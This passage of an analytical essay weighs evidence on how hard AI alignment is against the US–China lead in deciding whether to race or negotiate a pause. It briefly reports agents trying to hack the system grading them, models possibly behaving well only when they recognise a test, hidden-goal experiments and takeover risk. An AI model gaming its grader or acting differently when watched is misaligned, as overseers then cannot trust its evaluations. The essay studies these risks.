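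The largest survey of AI researchers, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, dates from late 2023 and appeared in a journal in 2025. Its extinction question closest to disaster as defined here was about the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would lead to extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The average answer was 19% and the median was 10%. These answers predate everything METR measured.

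At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes other than a loss of control. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Forbes Australia quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", though he gave no number. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

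None of these figures is a credence in hard alignment. Someone can think alignment is hard but expect governments to slow down in time, or expect developers to get lucky with an unfinished job. Consider two people who both put the probability of disaster at 15%:

| | Alignment is hard | Nobody slows down in time | Unfinished work leads to disaster | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 15% | 100% | 100% | 15% |
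| Second person | 60% | 50% | 50% | 15% |

The choice between racing and cooperating depends on the probability of disaster if nobody slows down, which is 15% for the first person and 30% for the second. In the earlier illustration, where an agreement has a 50% chance of holding and a disaster is as bad as winning is good, racing is the better choice only if that probability is below 18%. Under those assumptions, the first person should race and the second should negotiate, even though both would give the same answer in a survey.

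The 2023 survey hints that many researchers resemble the second person. More than half of respondents said alignment was harder than other problems in AI, yet the median probability of disaster was 10% or less. However, that comparison may not mean much now, because AI systems have solved many of those other problems since 2023.

### What the technical evidence shows about difficulty

Some of the best evidence that alignment might be manageable comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic. Training older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test with quite different, fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score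 but not the results of separate audits.

If teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour carries over to new situations, developers don't have to foresee every situation, and alignment looks like it would take months or years. But the models tested were older, and a model with a near-zero failure rate on one test could still fail in rarer or subtler ways. A more capable model might also recognise the test and behave well only there.

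In December 2026, Anthropic's own interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less hopeful. In an update on the team's priorities, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. So seven months after finding a method that worked in one case, Anthropic hadn't solved the general problem. This is consistent with the May result, since some kinds of training can carry over while most don't.

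The attack on Hugging Face in the summer also suggests that alignment is hard. Amodei describes agents that sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system grading them, which is the kind of behaviour Christiano worries about. He says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry. But the systems that failed were too weak to cause a disaster, and Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

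None of this evidence measures how many months alignment would take. An experiment on one generation of models can show that a method works, but a leader needs to know whether aligning the models takes longer with each generation, and by how much.

### Where the estimates fall among the thresholds

In Roussel and colleagues' main example, if a pause sets a state back six months, a lead of four to eight months corresponds to 0.1 to 0.2 units. If both governments think disaster is three times as bad as winning is good, a four-month lead puts them in an assurance game, and good inspections could bring about a mutual pause. With an eight-month lead, the United States pauses and China races. The published estimates of the lead are too imprecise to show which of these outcomes to expect. They are precise enough if both governments think disaster is less than 1.4 times as bad as winning is good,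 because both then race at either lead, or more than 4.3 times as bad, because both then pause.

Uncertainty about difficulty is much greater than uncertainty about the lead. Benchmark estimates of the lead differ by a factor of about two, while informed people disagree about whether alignment needs months or decades. In the race-to-the-precipice model with an enmity of 1, a leader eight months ahead reaches a safety level of 0.8 if complete safety takes ten months, but only 0.07 if it takes ten years.

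In Papenhausen's game, an agreement becomes possible at a 10% risk of disaster if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. The median researcher's estimate in the survey is exactly 10%, and the average is well above that, at 19%. If disaster is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, far above both estimates. Whether the surveyed risk is high enough for an agreement therefore depends on how bad extinction is compared with losing.

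The break-even formula shows which people would change their choice if they knew more. The table uses three possible values for the probability of disaster if nobody slows down: 10%, 25% (Amodei's figure, if we read it as the risk without a slowdown) and 60% (one reading of Christiano's "high risk").

| Chance that an agreement holds | Cost of disaster, *C* | Racing stops paying at | 10% | 25% | 60% |
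|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 86% | Race | Race | Race |
| 20% | 0 | 59% | Race | Race | Close to even |
| 50% | 1 | 18% | Race | Negotiate | Negotiate |
| 50% | 9 | 4% | Negotiate | Negotiate | Negotiate |

Better evidence about alignment would not change the choice for someone in the top or bottom row, who should focus on whether China would keep an agreement or on how much future generations count. For everyone in between, the present evidence allows either choice. Raising the chance that an agreement holds from 20% to 50% could matter as much as any discovery about alignment, and governments have more control over that chance than over what researchers discover.

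### Finding out before the lead is gone

According to Kaplan, Pachocki has proposed that laboratories pace themselves by adopting common limits on pretraining loss and other measures, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. The time they spend waiting at each limit would directly measure how hard alignment is. If they waited one month at the first limit, two at the second and four at the third, a leader six months ahead could guess that it wouldn't get past the fourth in time.

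The plan would work badly if a laboratory could become more capable while it waited. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Lorica adds that a limit on loss would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Lorica also says that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

Developers could also repeat the experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* on every new generation of models, with tests designed by people who took no part in the training. If good behaviour carried over to unfamiliar situations more reliably as models grew more capable, that would strongly suggest that alignment is manageable. Developers could also give a model a hidden goal on purpose and measure how long a separate team takes to find and remove it. METR could measure how much AI speeds up safety research, as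 it has done for capabilities. If the speedup is as large for safety, a lead of fewer months might still be long enough.

Good results from tests on current models would be less informative than bad ones, because methods that work on weak models may fail on strong ones. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard, and a test has a 90% chance of a good result if alignment isn't hard and a 60% chance if it is. A good result lowers the leader's estimate only to 40%, while a bad result raises it to 80%. The leader would need two independent good results to lower the estimate to 31%, just below the 35% at which the leader in the earlier illustration should race.

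Evidence also has to reach decision-makers in time. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the danger that AI will automate its research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed this threshold. The review came out on 5 November, so a government relying on it would have learned this almost four months late, which is about as long as the shortest estimates of the American lead.
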